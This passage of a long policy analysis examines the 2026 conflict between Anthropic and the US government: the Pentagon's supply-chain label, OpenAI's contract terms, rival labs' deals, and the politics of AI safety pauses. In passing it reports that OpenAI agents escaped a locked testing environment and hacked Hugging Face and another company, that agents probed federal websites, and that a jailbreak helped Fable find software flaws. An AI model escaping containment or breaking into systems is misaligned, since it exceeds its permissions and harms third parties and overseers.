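Lutnick announced on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). No law requires companies to get government approval before releasing a model, and compliance with the June executive order was voluntary. But Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not comply. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, also questioned the bureau's priorities.

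On 4 August the White House met Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to discuss how the government should review models before release. The White House had no plans to publish the details, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). Anthropic had asked for clear rules that applied equally to every leading developer, but without the details the public could not tell whether the rules met that request.

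By September, Commerce Secretary Lutnick was openly friendly toward Anthropic. Asked whether he trusted Amodei, he answered, "We trust Anthropic," and added, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." Curi (2026) published these remarks in *Lutnick* on 2 September, when Lutnick was hosting technology ministers from the G20 countries in North Carolina. Lutnick personally introduced Brown to the ministers, and Brown told the audience that he "really" loved a recent Trump post praising data centers.

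When asked about Amodei, Lutnick answered about the company instead, perhaps deliberately. His answer also made trust sound like a reward for obedience. He could not speak for the Pentagon, where Michael still stood by the label.

The friendlier contacts continued after the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September. Trump had dinner with Amodei two days later, and on 29 September Amodei stood with him and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg outside the West Wing after a White House meeting on AI. On 8 October, Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates* that the company wanted to brief every serious candidate in both parties on AI before the 2028 election.

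## Effects on Anthropic's business and on rival labs

Anthropic lost its business with the Pentagon because of the clashes, but the company kept growing. Its annualized revenue rose from $7 billion in October 2025, when Sacks made his accusation, to $65 billion in August 2026. OpenAI, Google and xAI took over much of the military work Anthropic lost.

### The losses Anthropic expected

Anthropic told the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in San Francisco, that if all the government's measures stood, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other customers connected to the Pentagon. It expected this to reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", according to the court.

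The Pentagon's July 2025 contract was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 1.4% of Anthropic's annualized revenue that October. Hegseth's order to military contractors was a much bigger threat, because it would have stopped them from buying Claude even for private work. Read literally, the order would also have covered Amazon, which supplies the Pentagon and is Anthropic's main cloud provider. Anthropic could then have lost computers it uses to run its models, which would have been much harder to survive than losing a customer.

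Some customers left. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract with Anthropic switched to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Neither of Hegseth's formal labels applied to that agency, which regulates food and medicine, so Trump's order, or fear of it, more likely caused the switch. Capital Brief reported that defense technology companies were also dropping Claude.

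More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the measures, as did investors, but the court did not say how many customers cancelled. Lin's injunction came only four weeks after the two posts, so nobody found out what the full ban would have cost. Anthropic made its forecast in a lawsuit that required it to show serious harm, which is a reason to treat the figures as a worst case. The defense part of the forecast may still have been roughly accurate, because the FASCSA label keeps Claude out of Pentagon work.

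### Growth that hid the damage

Anthropic's annualized revenue grew by an average of about 25% a month between October 2025 and August 2026. At the August rate, the company took in $3 billion every 17 days. If "multiple billions" means $3 billion, a loss of that size would be hard to see in the totals. The growth therefore does not prove that the clashes were harmless.

Anthropic's growth is poor evidence that the clashes helped its business. On the day of the ban, Axios was already calling that growth "staggering" and noting that the company dominated some kinds of business use. Bloomberg attributed part of the growth to demand for coding tools, which had little to do with the Pentagon.

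Amodei's stand in the dispute brought Claude "a flood of new users", according to Axios. But people who download a free app out of sympathy pay nothing at first, and some never will. The publicity probably helped Anthropic with the public while the label hurt it with contractors, but both effects seem small compared with the demand for its coding tools.

Anthropic also gave up some income voluntarily. In March Amodei promised to keep supplying the Pentagon at nominal cost for as long as necessary, so that troops would not lose their tools during a war.

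### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI published parts of its new contract on 28 February, the day after the ban. According to *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the Pentagon may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", which is essentially the term Anthropic had refused. But OpenAI also announced three "red lines" that prohibit using its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. The first two are much the same as Anthropic's limits.

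OpenAI's original terms allowed every lawful use and relied heavily on existing law to forbid the uses that crossed its red lines. The model may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon writes its own policy, and its directive on autonomous weapons allows them, so this term forbids little by itself. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to today's laws and policies even if the government later changes them. The published text cites the directive by its date, but the sentence about human control has no date, so a Pentagon lawyer could read it as referring to whatever policy is in force at the time.

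The original surveillance term was also weak because it ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information only in line with existing law. Nolan noted in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* (2026) that the government has often claimed it can legally buy and analyze Americans' commercial data in bulk. An agency could have used OpenAI's model to profile the nurse in the earlier example and claimed this was lawful.

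OpenAI later admitted that the deal had looked "sloppy and opportunistic". On 2 March it announced new terms that prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through personal data the government has bought. The NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies cannot use OpenAI's services without a separate agreement.

| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's agreement, as amended |
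|---|---|---|
| General rule | Any use outside the two limits | "All lawful purposes" |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control |
| Enforcement | The Pentagon's promise | The Pentagon's promise, plus OpenAI's own technical controls and staff |

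The amendment still has gaps. The word "deliberate" leaves out Americans whose data the military picks up while looking for someone else. The new ban also opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", so the Pentagon might argue that it forbids only what is already illegal. But the more natural reading is that the ban goes further than the law, because, according to the civil liberties groups that supported Anthropic, no federal statute stops agencies from buying this data.

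The timing of the Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI is awkward for the Pentagon. A source told Axios that the Pentagon's last offer to Anthropic, on 27 February, would have required the company to allow analysis of Americans' data bought from brokers. Three days later, OpenAI announced that the Pentagon had agreed not to use its models to track Americans with such data. In his memorandum, dated the same day as OpenAI's announcement, Michael counted Anthropic's wish to constrain the Pentagon "beyond what is in the law" as a security risk. Perhaps he thought OpenAI's clause only restated the law. The clause was also easier for the Pentagon to accept because it did not cover the intelligence agencies, which have the most use for such data.

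### Control through the cloud

OpenAI argues that its red lines are easier to enforce than Anthropic's because they do not depend on the contract alone. It runs its models in the cloud, so the Pentagon never receives a copy. It also keeps its own safeguards on the models, which it can update, and has engineers with security clearances working alongside the government.

OpenAI says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model installed on the weapon, which the agreement does not provide. This argument makes sense for a drone that may lose its connection when an enemy jams the signal. It is less convincing for a weapon with a reliable link, because a model in a data center could choose a target and send the coordinates.

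The arrangement also gives OpenAI a power that Anthropic never had. OpenAI says it can check for itself whether the Pentagon is crossing its red lines, and it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards. In principle, it could block a request in the middle of an operation, which is what Michael feared Anthropic might do. The Pentagon may trust OpenAI more because it accepts the "all lawful purposes" principle, but OpenAI's arrangement carries a greater risk that the supplier could interfere with a model in use.

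All of this is OpenAI's own account. The Intercept (2026) pointed out that neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon had released the full contract, so outsiders cannot check whether other clauses weaken the published ones.

### Amodei's memo and the replies

Amodei attacked OpenAI's Pentagon agreement on 27 February, before OpenAI had published any of its terms. His 1,600-word memo went to more than 2,000 employees, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. He described the agreement as 80% "safety theater". TechRadar reported that he also called OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" and accused the company of caring more about "placating employees" than about preventing misuse.

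In a memo, Amodei called OpenAI's staff "gullible" and its supporters "Twitter morons". Nolan reported that this upset people who had sided with Anthropic until then, because many OpenAI employees had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's usage limits. In an apparent reply to Amodei, Altman said it was "bad for society" for companies to abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. Amodei apologized for the memo, saying it did not reflect his "careful or considered views".

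His criticism of the surveillance terms had merit, since OpenAI strengthened them within days. The 80% figure is harder to defend, because OpenAI's technical controls are real protections if they work as described, and Anthropic had nothing similar on the Pentagon's systems. OpenAI had also asked the government to offer the same terms to every lab and to try to settle with Anthropic.

Anthropic's investors were pressing for calm in early March, but the talks with the Pentagon were nearly over. Amodei wrote on 5 March that his conversations there had been productive, but Michael then posted that there was "no active" negotiation.

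### The other labs' deals

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to use technology from eight companies on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, the startup Reflection, and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Oracle was added a few hours after the others, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Michael called the agreements a "counterstatement" to the dispute with Anthropic, and Defense One's *Pentagon will 'never again' rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026) reported his promise that the military would not depend on one vendor again.

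The Pentagon said it would use the companies' technology for "lawful operational use". Google's deal allows "any lawful government purpose", according to a Reuters report carried by Hiru News. Of the eight companies, only OpenAI is known to have anything close to Anthropic's limits in its contract. Others may have similar undisclosed clauses, particularly if the Pentagon offered them the same terms, as OpenAI had asked it to.

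In *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, Warren (2026) asked Hegseth on 6 July for the full text of all eight agreements and for any safeguards on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The senator also asked whether he had offered any of the companies narrower terms than he offered Anthropic, and whether OpenAI's wording had changed again since February. She also asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model. DW described Reflection as a maker of open-source AI. The Pentagon could run and modify an open-source model itself, so the developer would have no practical way to enforce a limit.

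Warren was also concerned by a *New York Times* report that defense officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections. The deals do put pressure on Anthropic, because when one lab refuses a use and its competitors allow it, the lab loses the sale and the military can go ahead anyway. That is an argument for putting such limits in a law that binds every supplier. Still, Anthropic's refusal may have led OpenAI to tighten its surveillance terms, which it did in the days after the public fight, when people were comparing the two companies closely.

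Neither the Pentagon nor the companies have said how much the new work is worth, so the rivals' gains are hard to measure. The reputation they gain may matter more than the fees. In March, heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready* reported that OpenAI was offering its services to US agencies through Amazon's cloud and expected government work to help it win larger business customers by showing that it was reliable.

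### Support from competitors and their staff

OpenAI told the government that it opposed the supply-chain risk label, even as it took over Anthropic's work. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. The 38 AI employees who wrote to the San Francisco court worried about silencing the people who best understand AI's potential for "catastrophic misuse". An engineer who finds that a model fails in dangerous ways may keep quiet if speaking up could lose the company its government contracts.

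Four technology trade associations worried about the cost of complying with the label and the precedent it set. One of them, the Software & Information Industry Association, represents AI developers, some of which presumably compete with Anthropic. The associations explained in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) that the rules for a FASCSA label apply to anything a contractor uses in performing an affected contract. Many of their members had used Claude to help create products they sold to the government, and had received no clear guidance on what to do about those products. For example, a company that wrote part of a logistics program with Claude's help in January and delivered it to the Army in May might wonder whether it had to rewrite the code, even though the program contains no copy of Claude.

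The associations worried more that the Pentagon could turn any disagreement over contract terms into a national security finding. If the Pentagon could skip the safeguards Congress had written, they argued, those safeguards protected no one, and technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether government work was worth the risk. They added that treating an American company like a foreign adversary would help China export its own AI.

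The brief's complaint about compliance costs is unsurprising, since trade associations often make it. Their warning about the precedent deserves more weight, because an AI developer interested only in its next sale might have welcomed the label. But companies show little sign so far of leaving the defense market. The Pentagon announced its eight new agreements nine days after the associations filed their brief.

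OpenAI's staff praised Anthropic's limits and OpenAI objected to the label, but this support gave Anthropic little leverage in the contract dispute. Hegseth could break with Anthropic because another leading lab was ready to sign that day.

### How easily the Pentagon replaced Claude

In March Michael said he was "pretty confident" that the military could replace Claude before Trump's six-month deadline. According to Breaking Defense, he thought the four leading models were proving largely interchangeable. The Pentagon had already installed OpenAI's model and planned to add Google's Gemini next.

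But the military was still relying on Claude in the war with Iran. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that draws on large amounts of classified data. Maven was helping to identify and prioritize targets in real time, according to a *Washington Post* report cited by Capital Brief.

The full transition took about seven months. In June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago", according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. According to a summary of the BBC's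 report in 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026), the Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but was late because Claude was in so many systems.

It is less clear whether the replacements are as good. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both". But he had led the failed negotiations, which gave him a reason to praise the replacements, and he was comparing new models with one that the Pentagon was removing and had little reason to update. Accuracy matters as well as speed in a system that ranks targets, and the Pentagon has published no comparison of the models' accuracy. Warren asked for details of the Pentagon's testing.

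One official told Vincent that he paid for Claude himself and could do in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. His account is weaker evidence for Claude than it sounds, because most of his complaint was about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work. He could not build AI agents on it or connect it to his email, and Claude would have the same limits there. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to the platform on 31 August, alongside Gemini.

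Claude was very hard to replace within days but not within months. This supports Michael's concern about depending on one supplier, since a war can be won or lost in less than seven months. It also means Anthropic's limits could never have restricted the military for long. Michael told reporters that relying on one model was a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". The Pentagon was already lining up other suppliers before the ban. The break with Anthropic probably sped this up, but the Pentagon could have added suppliers without labelling Anthropic a risk.

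## Why the government acted as it did

Officials, reporters and Anthropic's leaders explain the clashes in different ways. Lee, the Bloomberg columnist, thought in October 2025 that the company's principles had made it a target, which implies that officials were hostile to AI safety advocacy. Hegseth and Michael say they were defending the right of elected officials, not suppliers, to decide how the military lawfully uses its tools. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic has bucked the rules of Trump's Washington. It's cost them*, blamed the company's refusal to flatter or appease the White House, and Amodei made a similar point in his leaked memo. Critics of Sacks suspect that his policies serve investors and rival companies. Officials also say security concerns drove some of their decisions.

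All five explanations could be partly true, but they predict different things about the cases and about how officials would have treated other AI companies.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Where it fits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility to safety advocacy | Any lab that asks for rules or a slowdown suffers | Sacks's attacks in 2025 | Rivals asked for a slowdown without any known penalty |
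| Elected officials decide military use | The Pentagon rejects every supplier's limits and buys elsewhere | The ultimatum | The ban on civilian agencies; OpenAI's surveillance clause |
| Partisan distrust | A friendlier company with similar views gets gentler treatment | The insults; milder handling of OpenAI | The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic |
| Interests of rivals and investors | Rivals seek the penalties and escape similar ones | OpenAI's quick Pentagon deal | OpenAI opposed the label; officials also limited GPT-5.6 |
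| Security concern | Restrictions follow the danger, whoever made the model | The limits on Fable and GPT-5.6 | The NSA's use of Mythos; the response to OpenAI's escaped agents |

### Hostility to safety advocacy

Anthropic was the only major lab to back SB 53 in 2025, so its treatment that autumn cannot show whether Sacks objected to its views or to the company itself. The summer of 2026 is a better test because rival labs began asking for similar things.

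In June, OpenAI published a policy paper that differed from the White House on AI safety (Farrell, *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety*, 2026). On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if it ever became necessary. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). Altman said the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the "need" to slow down with White House officials (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

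Amodei published his own call for a slowdown on 12 September. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, and that Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement. Trump called the fears "a hoax" and asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He belittled Amodei in particular (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart*). Two weeks later, Trump and Amodei had dinner, which was their first one-on-one meeting, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted in *Trump Dined with the Anthropic CEO* (Goddard, 2026). None of the companies whose leaders backed a slowdown is known to have lost a contract over it, and the government imposed no new penalty on Anthropic.

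One weakness of this comparison is that Altman began calling for a slower pace after AI agents had started hacking companies, when the danger was easier to believe. OpenAI's support for New York's RAISE Act in 2025 was closer in time to Sacks's attack on Anthropic, and it drew no similar attack. As late as June 2026, Kahn wrote that no other tech company had faced such attacks from Trump's officials.

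The administration has also begun discussing AI's dangers with China. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in late September 2026 to share information about these dangers and coordinate efforts to keep AI safe. 凤凰网 reported that Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, had said days earlier that the two countries should talk about avoiding shared risks. Trump had also announced an "AI Force" to coordinate the response to AI systems that run out of control.

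The administration probably did not consider AI safety pure nonsense, or it would have had little reason to do any of this. But a government can want guardrails it negotiates itself and still resent a company that campaigns for rules at home. After meeting Xi, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The agreement is also weak evidence of what officials thought in February, because it came seven months after the ban on Claude.

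Safety advocacy alone therefore does not explain the penalties. It may explain why some officials already disliked Anthropic when the contract talks began.

### The right to decide on military use

Thayer (2026) puts the Pentagon's principle well in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*: a supplier cannot expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". He wants the people most accountable to Americans to set the terms of war.

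This best explains the ultimatum. Hegseth ordered the "any lawful use" clause for every AI supplier weeks before Amodei's public refusal. It also explains why the Pentagon kept its label on Anthropic after the Commerce Department had ended its dispute with the company. Anthropic had fixed Fable to Lutnick's satisfaction, but it had not dropped its two limits.

However, Thayer accepts that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business". His principle is a reason to drop Anthropic from military work, but not to stop the Treasury from using Claude.

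If the Pentagon objected to any supplier adding its own limits, it should also have refused OpenAI's amended contract, which bans tracking Americans through purchased data. Perhaps the Pentagon cared more that OpenAI had publicly accepted "all lawful purposes" before negotiating the exceptions. A customer may reasonably prefer a supplier that does not challenge its authority, but in that case the dispute was partly about deference and less about what the military could do with the model.

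### Distance from the president

When Trump won in 2024, several technology executives had reason to worry, including Mark Zuckerberg, who had suspended Trump from Meta's platforms after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. According to Kahn, nearly every major tech company except Anthropic then chose to flatter or appease the White House. Anthropic also did not hire a "Trump whisperer", someone with a personal line to the president. Washington insiders told Kahn that Anthropic's approach was naive, while the company's employees and some customers admired it.

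Anthropic also looked like a Democratic company to people around Trump. It had hired officials from the Biden administration, although its advisory council also included former Trump officials. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, reported that the White House and its allies, many of them from Florida, thought the company had too many Biden-era liberals and "strange Californians". Months before the September dinner, Anthropic staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump. White House officials advised against it because, a senior official said, "Dario's a little too weird" for the president.

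Two documents that circulated in September 2026 show what Trump's allies thought would turn him against Amodei. In the first, a memo, a political adviser outside the White House counted Amodei among the builders of effective altruism and accused the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" (some effective altruists work on shrimp welfare). Amodei has said he is not a member, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, also rejects the term. Opponents of Amodei sent the second document to the White House just before the dinner. *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner* (Curi, 2026) reports that this document mentioned his "deep Democratic ties" and presented the Pentagon dispute as proof that he "doesn't trust President Trump".

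Neither document is good evidence of why officials acted in February, because outsiders wrote the memo, nobody has established who wrote the brief, and both appeared seven months after the ban. They do show that people who know Trump expected loyalty to matter more to him than the wording of a contract. Hegseth's language was also personal. Kahn noted that Hegseth called Amodei "an ideological lunatic" at a congressional hearing in April.

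If personal and partisan distrust mattered, Anthropic should have gained from changing its manner without changing its policies, and to some extent it has. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* that the company appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, as its first chief global affairs officer in August. Tom Brown took over much of the contact with officials, and in September he praised both Trump's post about data centers and the administration's "ratepayer pledge". Curi described Brown as a fresh start for the company and blamed personality differences for some of the earlier trouble. But Brown had also spent June working through Fable's safeguards with government specialists, so it is unclear whether his technical fixes or his praise did more to win Lutnick over.

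Partisan distrust better explains how far the government went than why the fight began when it did. Anthropic's Democratic ties were publicly known in July 2025, when Trump's Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million, so something else must have started the fight. Once it had started, a civilian agency with no complaint about Claude had no obvious reason other than distrust to ban it.

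### Rivals and investors

It is natural to suspect that officials were helping Anthropic's competitors. Sacks invests in startups, and Musk, whose company supplies Grok to the military, endorsed Sacks's attack on Anthropic. OpenAI signed a Pentagon deal on the day of the ban.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has perhaps the clearest commercial interest. His company designs AI chips, Anthropic wants to limit its sales to China, and a slowdown might reduce demand everywhere. Garekar wrote that Huang dismisses AI's risks as overblown. While Huang was speaking at a Los Angeles conference on 14 September, he and Trump held a live five-minute phone call in which the president called the warnings a hoax.

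But a company can benefit from a decision without having caused it. OpenAI opposed the supply-chain risk label. The first known warning about Fable came from Amazon, which had a large investment in Anthropic to protect. Sacks had no known role in the Pentagon's decision, and in June he wanted Fable back on sale. Officials also restricted OpenAI's next model, which they would hardly have done if they were trying to favor OpenAI.

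This explanation fits chip exports best, where the administration loosened the rules, to Nvidia's benefit, despite its talk of beating China. Officials could answer that selling chips keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology. Either way, Anthropic disliked the policy, but the government did not adopt it as a punishment.

Commercial interests also gave the administration reasons to settle the dispute. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and Kahn put its value at $965 billion in June. Axios estimated that roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on optimism about AI. An administration that wants credit for the market's growth would take a risk by ruining one of the leading AI companies.

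### Security concern

If officials were acting on security grounds, they should have treated similar dangers alike, whichever company was responsible, and sometimes they did. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration wanted to approve access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer. In September the White House asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until it had made sure that American systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Because that request went to both companies, Anthropic's politics cannot explain it.

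In July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two other companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. The White House said it was monitoring the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*). By contrast, a jailbreak six weeks earlier that apparently harmed nobody had led to a worldwide export restriction on Anthropic.

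Some of the difference in how the government treated Anthropic and OpenAI may have an innocent explanation. Millions of people could use Fable, while OpenAI's agents were still in testing, so officials had no product to withdraw. OpenAI also stopped some of its training without waiting for an order. The administration may also have learned from the Fable episode how disruptive such an order could be. Even so, agents that had hacked two companies seem at least as alarming as a prompt that helped Fable find software flaws.

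Security is therefore a credible reason for the June restrictions, though it does not justify their breadth. It is a much less convincing reason for the February ban, because the NSA used Mythos two months later despite Michael's fears about Claude.

### Different agencies, different motives

Different agencies may have acted for different reasons. The Pentagon has hardly changed its position since February. Michael and Hegseth defended the label through a court defeat, a court victory, and months of friendlier contact between Anthropic and the White House. Their consistency is good evidence that they mean what they say about military control, whatever else they dislike about the company.

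Civilian officials changed their positions quickly. Bessent dropped Claude from the Treasury in March on Trump's orders, but by April he was helping to bring Anthropic back to the White House. Lutnick imposed the export controls in June and vouched for the company in September. Officials firmly opposed to Anthropic's views would not have changed position so fast, particularly while the company kept asking for stricter regulation.

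The NSA seems to have cared mostly about what the models could do. It used Mythos while the rest of its department was removing Claude, but in June it was among the agencies that wanted more fixes before Fable returned. A security agency might well want a powerful model for its own use and stronger safeguards on the version available to everyone else.

White House political staff worried about Amodei's manner, while Chief of Staff Susie Wiles met him to discuss Mythos. A source told Curi in September that the White House was trying "to get everyone seated at the table". This is more like a dispute within the administration than a campaign against safety. Such a dispute can still greatly harm a company if the most hostile official has the power to blacklist it.

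### What a lab that paused could expect

Anthropic refused two uses of Claude but kept selling it for all others. A lab that paused development for safety would instead withhold a future model, though it could keep selling all its existing ones. The Pentagon dispute is therefore only indirect evidence of how the government would treat such a lab.

Officials say they would not mind if companies held back technology they thought was unsafe. On 13 September Sacks told labs that were scared of their unreleased models, "I support your decision to be responsible", and said they should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". A week later Kratsios said a company that believed its technology was unsafe could simply stop, and did not need anyone to force it. He also said the government had enough tools for such problems and had used them before.

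OpenAI has tested this to a small extent. In August it announced a two-week pause in its latest models' reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model improves by trial and error. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Condon reported that OpenAI stopped training its latest models again in late September, after its agents behaved unexpectedly on federal websites, and that it expected to need more pauses.

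Neither pause is known to have led to punishment. But both followed incidents that had already embarrassed OpenAI, and neither took away a model the government was using. Officials might be less tolerant of a lab that paused for a year over a danger it had only predicted.

Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public for safety reasons, and federal agencies responded by asking for access. So officials can accept a lab's decision to keep a dangerous model off the market, at least when they can hope to use it themselves. It is not known how they would respond if a lab refused to give the government access.

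Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act is the closest evidence of how the government might respond if a lab withheld a model that the military badly wanted. He made the threat over two clauses in a contract for a product he already had, and he would have a stronger motive if the lab withheld the model entirely. However, an order forcing engineers to train a new model that they believed was unsafe would be harder to defend in court. Hegseth never carried out the threat, so no court has considered such an order.

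He also had less need to carry out the threat because other labs were willing to sell. If a lab paused while its rivals were close behind, the Pentagon could buy from them, and the main consequence for the lab would be lost business. The government would have no alternative if the lab was far ahead, or if all the leading labs paused together. Trump's comments about China and brakes suggest that he would most resist a joint pause, which is also the kind most likely to slow AI development as a whole. This is a guess based on one abandoned threat and some remarks to reporters, and the officials who welcomed voluntary pauses may have been sincere.

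### Anthropic's own promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards for models that reached certain levels of ability, such as being able to help make biological weapons. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the company committed to pausing development and release if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. On 24 February 2026, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic published a new version of the policy without that commitment.

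The promise had always been weaker than it looked because it came with an escape clause, which Anthropic broadened in the second version of the policy. The clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of ability without equivalent ones. Under the new policy, Anthropic starts from a lower level of safeguards. It keeps its existing protections whatever others do, but will adopt much stronger ones only if other companies do so too or if it has a clear lead. It also promises a public report on its models' risks every three to six months and a list of nonbinding safety goals.

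Williams and Freund disliked the change at first. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other labs will use it as an excuse. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they decided it was better for the company to admit this than to leave in place a promise it would probably break.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for changing its safety pledge: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for more capable models alone, and there was "an anti-regulatory political climate". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that promises to act alone made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*). Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows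 AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the policy's warning that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

Because of the timing, some people wondered whether the Pentagon had pushed Anthropic into the change. A source told CNN's Duffy and Eadicicco that the two matters were unrelated. An anonymous denial is weak evidence, but the revision's history supports it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, had been pushing for it for about a year, since well before Michael took charge of the Pentagon's AI work. The change also gave Hegseth nothing he had asked for. He wanted Anthropic to drop its two limits on military use, which Amodei refused to do two days later.

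By Anthropic's own account, the government influenced the decision indirectly. The company had hoped that its thresholds would help persuade governments to require similar safeguards from everyone, but Washington prioritized competition and growth. Anthropic's commercial position also mattered. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei had spoken of "commercial pressure" in an interview, and Firstpost reported that the company had cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

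In June, Anthropic became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause development, which would bind its rivals too, Axios reported. Clark told CNN that the industry was driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake, but the company did not call for an immediate pause of its own, according to Quartz (2026). A summary by Fudan University noted that Anthropic thought one lab stopping alone would accomplish much less.

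On 30 November 2026, Deutscher reported, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. OpenAI announced a similar step within hours. Anthropic says it has not promised more because its competitors would carry on without it. The Pentagon had strengthened that argument in February, when it replaced Anthropic with OpenAI within hours.
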